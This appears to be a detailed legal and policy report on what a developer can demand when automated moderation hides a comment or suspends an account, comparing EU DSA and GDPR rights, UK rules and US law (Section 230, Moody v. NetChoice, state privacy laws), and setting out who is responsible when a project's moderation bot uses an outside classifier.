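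In the centre's first reporting period, which began in November 2024, YouTube gave it no information about the content in most of the 343 eligible disputes involving the platform, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube replied that the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards for users' data.

Privacy is a poor reason for leaving thousands of disputes undecided when the people whose posts are at issue want a decision. In a suspension case, the outside body is asking for the user's own post, and the user has asked it to review the case. Platforms are right to ask how the body will protect the data, particularly when a case file mentions other people, but the two organisations can agree on safeguards.

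A statement of reasons that quotes the comment would help here too, because the contributor could then give the comment to the dispute body even while locked out of the account. The contributor could also request the record under the GDPR, although Mekić's experience with X suggests that this may take a while.

The published numbers come from large consumer services, so they are of little use in predicting how a developer would fare. Each dispute settlement body is certified for specific areas of expertise, and the contributor would need to find a body whose areas cover disputes about developer platforms.

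### What platforms report about their automation

The yearly reports must describe how a service uses automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. From July 2025 the Commission required platforms to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight social media platforms' first reports in the new format with 630 million database records from the same platforms. Both sources cover the second half of 2025, so in principle they should agree.

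According to the database, moderation ranged from almost fully automated at TikTok to almost fully manual at X. The table compares some of those records with the companies' own reports. The precision and recall figures come from the platforms themselves.

| Platform | Database records | The platform's own report | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | A similar share for actions under its terms | 98% | 94% |
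| Facebook | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation | 96% | 52% |
| Pinterest | 99% found by people and decided with partial automation | Very high levels of full automation | 96% | 93% |
| X | Almost no automation, and no actions under its terms | 20.9 million actions under its terms | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | About 170,000 own-initiative actions under its terms | About 30 million such actions | 86% | 0.15% |

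X's database records are hard to believe. Nearly all of them describe manual decisions made on the day the user posted the content, and nearly all classify that content as synthetic media. Trujillo and colleagues call the timing implausible. X's report was much more complete than its database records, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the report and the records.

LinkedIn is probably the closest of the eight to a developer platform, because people's accounts are tied to their work. It reported about 4 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained about 150,000. The study cannot establish whether such gaps come from mistakes or different ways of counting, or which source is more accurate.

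The accuracy figures are also hard to use. YouTube's recall of 0.15% would mean that its systems caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' content, while its figure for advertisements was 99.96%. The company almost certainly measured different things in the two cases. Facebook reported an overall accuracy of 100%, after rounding, and a recall of 52%. Both can be true because accuracy counts every acceptable post that the software correctly leaves alone. On GitHub, where about 0.76% of discussions are toxic, a classifier that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate. Readers of these reports should ignore accuracy and look for precision and recall, with an explanation of how the company measured them.

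Very large platforms also have to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. This could have shown whether classifiers make more mistakes in Portuguese than in English, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead. A developer platform below the very large threshold does not have to publish this breakdown, so its users may never learn how well its classifier handles their language.

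### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission supervises very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. National regulators are mainly responsible for the rest, which would include a mid-sized developer platform.

In its main case on complaints, the Commission issued preliminary findings in October 2025 that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not let users give reasons or evidence when they appealed (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). The Commission also objected to unnecessary steps and confusing design in the tools for reporting illegal content. Under such a system, a contributor could appeal but could not explain that the code was their own.

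The case ended with binding commitments from Meta, which has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the changes. Users will be able to write an explanation in a text box and attach up to three files. They will reach the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, and Meta will separate those reports from reports about breaches of its own rules.

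Securing the text box took 31 months from the opening of the proceedings in April 2024, but the case gives other platforms a fairly clear minimum standard. A developer platform whose appeal form is a single button should expect its regulator to object.

The Commission's fines have mostly attracted more attention than this case, but they are less informative for a contributor. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) reports that its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading "verified" badges, the register of advertisements and researchers' access to data. None of those grounds was a missing explanation or a poor complaint system. PPC Land (2026) also reports a €200 million fine against the online marketplace Temu in May 2026.

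On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. One is that Meta's tools for reporting such advertisements are inadequate (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before the Commission decides.

### Whether human review becomes a formality

A platform that receives tens of millions of complaints may be tempted to have its staff approve whatever the software recommends. Staff would then be involved, as the law requires, but might not think about each case.

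Platforms reversed their original decisions in 39% of the complaints they decided in late 2025, which is some evidence that reviewers do not simply approve every decision. But the figure does not show how carefully anyone considered the other 61%, or how much of the work was done by software in the successful cases.

Careful review is possible even at this volume, so whether review is a formality depends largely on what companies are prepared to spend. At five minutes each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 3.8 million hours. If a full-time reviewer works 900 hours in half a year, the platforms would need roughly 4,200 reviewers between them, compared with about 420 at half a minute per complaint. YouTube alone reported 6,024 moderators whose work does not depend on language, though they also have other duties.

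Time alone may not be enough if the software's answer influences the reviewer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a short justification, another saw arguments for and against several possible laws, and a third had no help. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI's advice wrong.

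When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than those who saw one suggestion. A correct single suggestion led to faster decisions, but single suggestions did not improve people's written reasons and sometimes made those reasons worse. The participants were reporting posts, not deciding complaints, and professional reviewers may be harder to mislead. Even so, a review screen that displays "toxic, 0.87" above the comment encourages reviewers to follow the score when it is wrong. A platform could show the contributor's explanation and the thread first, and reveal the score only after the reviewer has reached a view.

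Outside dispute bodies provide a check on careless reviewers, but they see very few cases. The Appeals Centre had 12,000 eligible disputes in a year, compared with 45.3 million complaints in six months.

The worry is therefore reasonable for the largest services, and the DSA's loose wording on supervision adds to it. The worry is much less persuasive for a developer platform. If a tenth of the 2,528 flags in the earlier example led to complaints, one person spending ten minutes on each could answer them all in about 42 hours.

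### Whether reporting duties encourage automation

A moderator who hides a comment by hand must identify the rule, describe the facts and record how the comment came to their attention. A classifier can record this information as it acts. Requiring platforms to explain each restriction therefore makes human moderation more expensive relative to automated moderation, and requiring them to send every explanation to a database widens the gap. Platforms must also publish their median time for acting on reports of illegal content, which gives them an incentive to act quickly.

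Other duties make automation more expensive. A platform has to disclose its software's error rates, and it needs staff to handle complaints about the software's mistakes. If a classifier wrongly hides thousands of comments, the cost of handling the complaints may cancel out the savings from automating the first decision.

The available data do not show which effect is stronger. The eight platforms in the 2026 study had the same duties but reported very different levels of automation, which suggests that the duties do not determine how a company moderates. But part of that variation comes from X's implausible records. The database also has no entries from before September 2023, so it cannot show how much platforms automated before the DSA. Large platforms would need software to handle hundreds of millions of decisions under any law.

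The effect on record-keeping is more plausible, because someone who has to file thousands of statements will want standard categories and prewritten explanations. That may be one reason so many database records are vague. A developer platform can automate the paperwork and leave the decision to a moderator. The software can fill in the date, the link to the comment and the complaint deadline, while the moderator chooses the rule and writes one sentence about why the comment breaks it.

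## User rights in the United States

A contributor in Ohio who receives the same seven-day suspension as one in Lyon can demand very little from the platform. The platform wrote the contract between them, a federal statute blocks most lawsuits over moderation, and the First Amendment limits what a state can do to help. Privacy laws in some states let developers see their records, but they rarely help anyone get an account back.

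### The contract

GitHub's terms of service have long allowed the company to suspend or close an account at any time, without notice and for any reason or none. A user who proves that the classifier misread "this hack is stupid" therefore hasn't proved a breach of contract. In Mekić's case against X, a Dutch judge held that similar terms were unfair to consumers. American judges can also refuse to enforce grossly one-sided terms, but they rarely do so for suspended users, and someone with a free account may be unable to show a financial loss.

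In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeal court rejected a suit by Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer whom Twitter had banned over posts about transgender people. Twitter's terms let it suspend accounts for any reason or none. The court also held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act barred her claims, including the one for breach of contract.

The contributor would have a better case if the platform had broken a specific promise, such as a promise that a person would review every suspension within three days. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 did not bar contract claims over Meta's alleged promises to act against scam advertisements. The contributor could argue that their claim also rests on a broken promise, whether or not the suspension was justified, though platforms can avoid such claims by promising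 less.

### What Section 230 protects

Section 230(c)(1) (*47 USCS § 230*) forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2)(A) bars liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the provider or user considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Subsection (c)(2)(B) also protects those who give others the technical means to restrict such material, which could include the supplier of a toxicity filter.

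Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York court had held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards, so a service that moderated nothing would have been safer from liability.

Subsection (c)(1) plainly helps a platform sued over a post it left up. It also helps with posts the platform took down, because of an influential appeals court decision, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, the court read the subsection as barring suits over a publisher's traditional functions, including decisions to "withdraw" content.

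This reading matters because (c)(1) has no good-faith condition. Suppose the contributor alleges that the platform suspended them as a favour to a rival. Under (c)(2)(A), a judge would have to consider the platform's motives, but under (c)(1) the judge may dismiss the case without doing so. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the broad reading makes (c)(2)(A) largely redundant. His textual argument is good, but lower courts have mostly kept the broad reading.

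Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law. In July 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230(c)(1) overrode a requirement to monitor and filter content in a Texas law meant to protect minors.

### The Florida and Texas laws

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws meant to give users rights against large platforms. Legislators in both states said they wanted to stop platforms from silencing conservatives. The table lists the main duties the laws place on platforms, as described in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) and in court filings.

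| | Florida, S.B. 7072 | Texas, H.B. 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Over $100 million in yearly revenue or 100 million monthly users, broadly defined | Over 50 million monthly US users, with posting as the primary purpose |
| Limits on moderation | Consistent treatment, with special protection for political candidates and journalistic enterprises | No removal or demotion based on viewpoint |
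| Explanation | Within seven days, with a "thorough rationale" and how the platform found the post | At the time of removal, with the reason |
| Appeal | No comparable appeal duty among the disputed provisions | A decision within 14 days, not counting weekends |
| Reports of illegal content | No comparable duty among the disputed provisions | A good-faith assessment within 48 hours, not counting weekends |

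A developer platform could fall under the Florida law. The *Order Denying the Motions to Dismiss and to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2025) gave "social media platform" a wider meaning than the everyday one. The Texas definition fits developer platforms less well, because people use them primarily to store and build software.

Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged both laws. The federal appeals court for Florida blocked most of that state's law, while the appeals court for Texas upheld the Texas law and said that moderation was not speech. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed to set both judgments aside because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. The associations had challenged the laws as a whole, so they had to show that the unconstitutional applications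 substantially outweighed the valid ones.

As guidance for the lower courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does, when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, and that a state may not override those choices to produce a better balance of opinions. The majority concluded that Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to feeds such as Facebook's.

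The Court left much undecided, including how the laws apply to direct messages and whether the duties to explain are valid. It also did not consider feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards. In a separate opinion joined by two other justices, Justice Samuel Alito doubted that a platform can claim the result as its own expression if it leaves all curation to its users, and gave Reddit as an example. His doubt could extend to a platform moderated by volunteer maintainers, but it would be weaker if the platform enforces its own rule against insults.

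The Florida case is now heading for trial. In June 2026, Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida refused to decide it for either side on the written record (*Order Denying Summary Judgment*, 2026). He rejected Florida's argument that the First Amendment does not protect curation by algorithm, reasoning that people adopt the standards and build them into the software. He said a platform's use of such technology may still affect how much regulation the Constitution allows.

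When Mekić sued X in Amsterdam, X made a similar argument about people setting its software's parameters, and lost. That case concerned whether a human had taken part in a decision about a single user, while the Florida case concerned whether the platform's choices as a whole were expressive. A company can therefore truthfully tell an American court that its classifier expresses its editorial policy and still have to admit to a European court that software alone suspended a user.

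Hinkle also thought Florida's demand for consistency was probably too vague. He remarked that it would be hard to call a decision inconsistent if a preprogrammed algorithm had made it. A classifier that flags "kill the child process" every time is consistent, so a consistency rule would not help the contributor much.

Both sides in the Florida case still follow the part of the original court order that survived the first appeal. That part blocks the duty to explain individual decisions but leaves in place duties to publish moderation standards and announce changes. In Texas, the disputed provisions were still blocked in August 2025, according to NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* lists the Texas case as ongoing. The appeals court sent the case back in November 2024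 for more evidence on how platforms moderate and what explanations would cost them.

Some government agencies develop software in the open and take comments from anyone. If such an agency blocked a contributor for criticising its policies, it might violate the First Amendment, though it could probably enforce a neutral rule about staying on topic. The contributor's claim would be against the agency, not the company hosting the code.

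### Whether forced explanations burden speech

The Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether the duties to explain "unduly burden expression". That test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. It lets a state require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

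NetChoice and CCIA argue that the test does not apply, because explaining an editorial decision is not advertising. They say Texas is compelling platforms to speak and to reveal sensitive details of their editorial judgment. They compare the duty to explain removals to a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from politicians they had criticised, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1974. A platform that must explain millions of removals might decide to remove less. The appeals court that reviewed Florida's social media law agreed with much of this and thought the duty would probably discourage moderation.

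The appeals court in the Texas case disagreed because platforms already had complaint systems and only needed to expand them. Alito also thought *Zauderer* should apply. He questioned why explaining an automated removal would discourage YouTube from making it, and noted that platforms already had to give reasons under the DSA. He wrote that evidence that companies comply in Europe without giving up moderation might help the states prove that the burden is acceptable.

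Platforms in Europe have sent explanations on an enormous scale and still moderate heavily, which supports Alito's view of the burden. But the vague reasons common in the DSA's database take far less work to write than the "thorough rationale" Florida demands. Platforms might also have removed even more content without the duty to explain.

The penalties also differ. Florida's law allows courts to award users up to $100,000 for each proven claim over a missing explanation, so a hundred such claims could cost a platform up to $10 million. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the duty to explain, by seeking a court order and legal costs. Platforms therefore have much more reason to fear giving a poor explanation in Florida, and the Texas duty looks easier to defend.

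A law requiring platforms to explain moderation decisions can still face a compelled-speech objection even if it is inexpensive to follow. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The court thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A notice that software hid a comment under rule 4 is much closer to a plain statement of fact, so a state would have a better chance with a law that required platforms to tell contributors only which comment was hidden, under which rule, and whether software made the decision.

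### What state privacy laws add

About twenty states have general consumer privacy laws, most of which give residents rights to see, correct and delete their data. Virginia and many other states exclude people acting in a commercial or employment context, so a developer using a work account may have no rights under those laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has no such exclusion. It covers businesses with yearly revenue above about $26.6 million and some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data.

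Under the CCPA, information that people have made available to the general public is not personal information, so the law probably doesn't cover the contributor's public comment. The GDPR covers both the comment and the score. The CCPA does cover inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone's behaviour or attitudes, which could include the platform's conclusions about the contributor. In 2022 California's attorney general said that people could request such inferences even when the business drew them from public sources.

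On that reading, a Californian contributor could ask for their reputation rating and probably their strike count. Their right to see the score of 0.87 is less certain, because the score describes one comment and may not be part of a profile. The business normally has 45 days to reply and can withhold trade secrets, such as the design of the model.

The right to delete is narrower. In California it covers data the business collected *from* the person, which would not include a score the platform generated. The contributor could instead ask the platform to correct an inaccurate strike. Virginia's right to delete may reach further because it also covers data a company obtained *about* someone. Businesses can refuse deletion in several situations, such as when they need the data for security. In nearly every case only state authorities can enforce these rights, so a contributor whose request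 goes unanswered can complain but usually cannot sue.

### Whether a suspension is a "significant decision" in California

California's privacy agency has also made rules on automated decisions. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses it for a "significant decision". A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, consider it alongside other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. This resembles the European test for meaningful human review.

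A significant decision is one that provides or denies financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation, or healthcare. Hiding the contributor's comment is not a significant decision, so these rules don't require the platform to offer an opt-out when its classifier does this.

Closing an account is harder to classify. A freelance developer might lose a client as a result, but the platform has not decided whether to hire the developer or what to pay them. The natural reading is that the rules cover decisions about work, not the loss of access to a tool used for work. Article 22 of the GDPR is broader, because whether it applies depends on how seriously a decision affects the person.

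The answer could change if the platform also arranged the work. If it runs a marketplace that assigns paid programming jobs and its classifier removes a developer from the list, that looks like denying an independent contracting opportunity. The platform would then have to give notice before using the classifier, explain on request how it reached the result, and either let the developer opt out or offer an appeal to a qualified person.

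Other states use similar lists. Minnesota goes further than most by letting people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and ask for a new assessment if the data was wrong. Connecticut added a right to challenge such results in July 2026. But both rights apply only to decisions about things like jobs, loans or housing, so neither clearly covers a suspended developer account.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

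The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Covered platforms are services open to the public that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, and they may include developer platforms.

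The Act gives the person in the picture a substantial new right, but it gives the poster no rights. It does not require platforms to hear the poster's side, and it protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. Federal copyright law is fairer to posters. A developer whose code is removed after a copyright complaint can send a counter-notice. To keep its protection from liability, the platform must then generally restore the code within 14 working days unless the complainant sues.

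In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for public comment on platforms that ban, shadowban or otherwise limit users' access because of their speech or affiliations. A platform that promises human review and provides none could face FTC action for deceiving consumers. But the inquiry created no right to reinstatement, and users cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves. If the FTC tried to change a platform's mix of opinions, it would also face the First Amendment objection in *Moody*.

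In August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned 13 technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws such as the DSA could break American consumer law. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was among them.

In December 2025, a group of senators led by Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment. Repeal would remove one obstacle for a contributor suing over a hidden comment, but the platform could still rely on its terms and the First Amendment. The platform would also face more lawsuits over comments it left up, so it might lower its threshold for hiding comments.

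### What the contributor can demand in each place

The table assumes that the platform's software hid a rude but lawful comment and suspended the account that posted it.

| Demand | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes, for both measures | Mainly when software alone makes a significant decision | No general right; the Florida and Texas duties are blocked |
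| Complaint to the platform | Yes, unless a small company is exempt | In some cases, such as scanning software used in breach of the terms | Only if the platform offers one |
| Independent review | A certified dispute body or a court | A court; Ofcom does not decide individual complaints | A court, but Section 230 defeats most claims |
| Human review of an automatic suspension | Yes, if the effect is significant, in most cases | Yes, if the effect is significant | Generally no, even under California's rules |
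| Copy of the score and strikes | Yes, with limited exceptions | Yes, with limited exceptions | In some states, with uncertainty about single scores |
| Correction of a wrong strike | Yes | Yes | In most states with a general privacy law |

A platform that serves both Europe and the United States could send its American users the same kind of explanations it already writes for Europeans. Ferguson's warning should not discourage this, because it concerned censoring Americans, and telling a developer which rule they broke is not censorship. The software already exists, so most of the extra cost would be paying people to read users' replies.

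## Who is responsible when a developer platform or project runs a classifier

A platform that runs its own classifier is the data controller for the scores. On a developer platform, a volunteer can also install a classifier, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

Suppose the maintainer of a small open source library is tired of rude reviews and installs a moderation bot. Whenever someone comments on a pull request, the platform passes the comment to the bot. The bot sends it to an outside company's model, receives a score and hides the comment if the score is above 0.80. One night, while the maintainer is asleep, the comment "Kill the child process, this hack is stupid" scores 0.87, so the bot collapses it to one line that readers must click to open.

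### Who decides and who follows instructions

Under the GDPR, a party's role depends on what it decides, regardless of the role named in its contract. According to the EDPB's general guidance, a controller decides the purpose and the essential means, such as which data to use and how long to keep them, while a processor can choose technical details, such as the type of server.

| Party | What it decides | Probable role in scoring and hiding |
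|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Whether to use the bot, on which comments and at what threshold | Controller |
| Bot's author | How the software works | Processor if the author runs it for projects, neither if the author only publishes the code |
| Model's vendor | How the model turns text into a score | Processor, unless the vendor reuses the comments |
| Platform | Which bots it allows and what data they receive | Controller for hosting the comment, possibly a joint controller for passing it on |

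The maintainer is a controller even if they never see a score. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that a German training company with a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting data about the page's visitors, although the company received only anonymous statistics. The company had set up the page and could choose criteria for the statistics. The maintainer has more control than the company had, because the bot scores nothing until the maintainer installs it.

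Being a volunteer probably doesn't exempt someone from responsibility. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, wrote about her colleagues on a web page. In 2003 the Court held that the exemption for personal or household activity did not cover her, because anyone could read the page. The bot hides comments and publishes nothing, but it still acts on strangers' contributions to a public project.

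The maintainer therefore needs a legal ground, must tell contributors about the bot, and normally has a month to reply if someone asks for their score. These duties are a heavy burden for a volunteer. If a foundation or company runs the project and sets its moderation policy, that organisation is probably the controller instead of the maintainer.

For a maintainer based outside the EU, these duties depend on whether the project targets or monitors people in the EU. Offering them free software can count as targeting, but the fact that they can download it isn't enough. A bot that keeps a running tally for each contributor looks more like monitoring than one that scores a comment and keeps no record.

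The bot's author has no role under the GDPR if the maintainer runs the published code on their own server, because the author receives no comments. An author who runs the bot as a service for 4,000 projects is a processor for each of them, and needs each controller's authorisation to pass comments to the model's vendor. An author who combines flags from all those projects into a reputation rating becomes a controller for the rating, since no maintainer asked for it.

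A vendor that trains its own models on the comments is a controller for the training. The maintainer may share responsibility for sending the comments, but probably not for what the vendor does later. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court divided responsibility this way between Facebook and a clothing shop that had put a "Like" button on its website.

The platform's role is the least certain. Providing a general interface that passes comments to any approved bot probably doesn't make the platform jointly responsible for this bot's decisions. The case for joint control is much stronger if the platform offers the classifier as a built-in option and sets its threshold. Joint controllers must agree on who handles which obligations, but the contributor can exercise their rights against either of them, so they can go to the platform if the maintainer doesn't respond.

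### Whether the maintainer is a "provider" under the DSA

The DSA's duties apply only to providers of intermediary services that someone normally pays for. The maintainer stores nothing for the contributor and charges nothing. Under the DSA, the maintainer and the contributor are both "recipients" of the platform's service, so the maintainer probably doesn't have to give anyone a statement of reasons.

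It is less clear whether the platform owes the user a statement of reasons. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers restrictions a hosting service imposes on content that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. If a maintainer's bot enforces the project's own ban on insults, the platform has not imposed such a restriction. But if a platform relies on maintainers to enforce its own terms, it should not be able to avoid the duty by leaving enforcement to volunteers. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

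The contributor may therefore have less protection under the DSA when a project's bot hides the comment than when the platform does. They keep their GDPR rights but have to exercise them against a volunteer.

A project that runs its own code-hosting server stores the comments itself. If a company operates the server as part of its business, the project could well be a hosting service and, if its discussions are public, an online platform. This is less clear for a server that volunteers run on donations. EU law accepts that someone other than the user, such as an advertiser, can pay for a service, but occasional donations may not be enough.

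### What *Russmedia* means for users' posts

The classifier's scores are only part of the personal data in this example. A comment may also contain data about someone other than its author, like the one claiming that Lena wrote garbage when she was off sick. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice considered who is responsible for such data.

An unknown person posted an advertisement on the Romanian marketplace publi24.ro that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, which runs the site, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had copied it. She sought damages from Russmedia for non-material harm (Wahl, 2025, *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces*).

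The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), a user placed the advertisement, but it reached internet users only because of the marketplace. Russmedia's terms also let it copy, change and pass on users' content for its own purposes. The Court treated Russmedia and the advertiser as joint controllers.

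The Court said a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes. If not, it must refuse to publish unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception in Article 9 applies. It must also take security measures against the copying of these advertisements. The Court said these duties were not the general monitoring that EU law forbids authorities to impose, although it's hard to see how a marketplace could find the sensitive advertisements without checking all of them.

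Lawyers disagree about how far the Russmedia judgment goes. Reed Smith sees a potential shift from acting on complaints to preventing harm before publication. Woods (2025) reports that some people think the judgment reshapes the duties of online operators, while others question how far it applies beyond its facts. A commentary on LexBlog notes that the Court's Advocate General had regarded Russmedia as only a processor of the sensitive data in advertisements. It also objects that the Court moved very quickly from calling the marketplace a controller to deriving specific screening duties from general principles.

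That objection has force. A code discussion carries a much lower risk of serious harm than an anonymous advertisement for sexual services, and GitHub's terms have long limited its licence over users' content largely to running the service. But the Court pointed out that the advertisement reached the public only through the marketplace, and a pull request comment likewise reaches the public only through the developer platform. The platform would therefore be unwise to assume that it is only a processor.

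A toxicity classifier would not satisfy a duty to screen for sensitive data. "Lena is recovering from surgery, so her patch will be late" would score close to zero for toxicity, but it reveals health data. To catch it, a platform would need a second classifier that checks everyone's comments for sensitive information and holds some of them back, which would intrude considerably on people who mostly want to discuss code. It would be more proportionate to remove such remarks quickly on request and use automatic checks only where the remarks are likely to cause serious harm, though this may not be enough under *Russmedia*.

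### Sending comments to an outside company

If the vendor is a processor, the maintainer needs a contract with it that meets Article 28 of the GDPR. Among other things, the contract must require the vendor to act only on documented instructions, keep the data secure, help with access requests, and delete or return the data when the service ends. A volunteer will have to accept a large company's standard terms. The law allows that, but the maintainer is still responsible for choosing a vendor whose terms are good enough.

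Retention is easy to overlook because the same comment can be stored on the platform, in the bot's log and on the vendor's servers. If the contributor deletes the comment, only the platform's copy disappears automatically. The bot should therefore keep as little as possible, perhaps just a link to each comment it hid. It also doesn't need to send usernames to the vendor, because the notification it receives from GitHub includes the usernames of both the commenter and the person who opened the pull request.

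If the maintainer is in the Union and the vendor is in the United States, the transfer needs its own justification. The simplest is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which the European Commission accepts that certified American companies protect data adequately. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025 in a case brought by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed. If the vendor isn't certified, the maintainer would probably need the Commission's standard contractual clauses and an assessment of the risks to the data in the United States.

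In Lindqvist's case, the Court held that putting data on a web page was not in itself a transfer abroad. Deliberately sending a copy of a comment to a chosen American company is different, even if the comment is already visible worldwide. The privacy statement that GitHub (2026) brought into force on 27 April has a section on the framework, but GitHub's arrangements don't cover a vendor that the maintainer chose.

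### The end of Perspective API and one alternative

Many moderation bots have used Perspective API, Google's text-scoring service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another. Maintainers who still use it should check what their bot does when it gets no score, because a badly written bot might hide everything or stop working without alerting anyone.

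Perspective's documentation has long said that the service may store submitted comments and use them for research and to improve the service, unless the developer sets "doNotStore" in the request. A 2021 copy of Google's general API terms included "controller-controller" data protection terms, which fit a company that uses data for its own purposes. If those terms governed Perspective, a maintainer could not treat Google simply as a processor. The closure notice doesn't mention what will happen to stored comments.

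Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the model changed without version numbers or disclosure. The same threshold of 0.80 could therefore hide different comments from one month to the next, and a maintainer asked to explain an old decision could not have rerun the version that made it.

Google Cloud's Natural Language API, a paid text-analysis service, has better terms for this purpose, consistent with the role of a processor. Google Cloud says it uses submitted text only to provide the service and shares it only with suppliers that help it do so, under confidentiality obligations. However, the API's moderation feature has returned scores for topics such as health, religion and politics as well as for insults. A bot should discard the topic scores immediately, because a log of which developers discuss religion is far more sensitive than a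 log of who posted insults.

Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend general language models as a replacement. According to Discourse's *Google Perspective API*, these models offer similar detection with more flexibility and at lower cost. The maintainer would have to check whether the vendor trains on the text and how long the vendor keeps it, since some vendors store requests for about 30 days to look for misuse.

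A project that runs a small model on its own server needs no contract with an outside company and no transfer of data to one. ToxiShield's filter is small enough for this, although it performed badly when other researchers tried it on whole GitHub discussions.

### When an employer scores its staff's code reviews

If a software company in Munich instead runs the classifier on its employees' code reviews, the company is the controller and the vendor is normally its processor.

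Consent is even less useful in a workplace than on a public platform, because an employee can't easily refuse a request from the person who decides on promotions. The EDPB considers it unlikely that employees can freely consent to most uses of their data at work. Consent could still work for an optional tool that suggests politer wording and reports nothing to managers. For anything else, the company would probably rely on legitimate interests and have to show why ordinary management is not enough. German law also gives a works council, which represents the staff, a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

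The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what a system is for. Its high-risk category includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. That clearly covers a dashboard that shows managers a monthly toxicity score for each reviewer, but probably not a private writing aid. The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people, so the dashboard would not be exempt.

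An employer using a high-risk system must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company builds the dashboard from a general language model, it may also take on the heavier duties of a system's maker, including risk management and technical documentation. The EU has postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The GDPR and employment law apply in the meantime.

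The high-risk category concerns work relationships, so it would not normally cover volunteers. But on many open source projects, paid staff and volunteers comment on the same pull requests. A company that maintains such a project could run the bot on every comment without using it to evaluate employees. It should keep the scores out of their performance reviews, because using them there would change the system's purpose.

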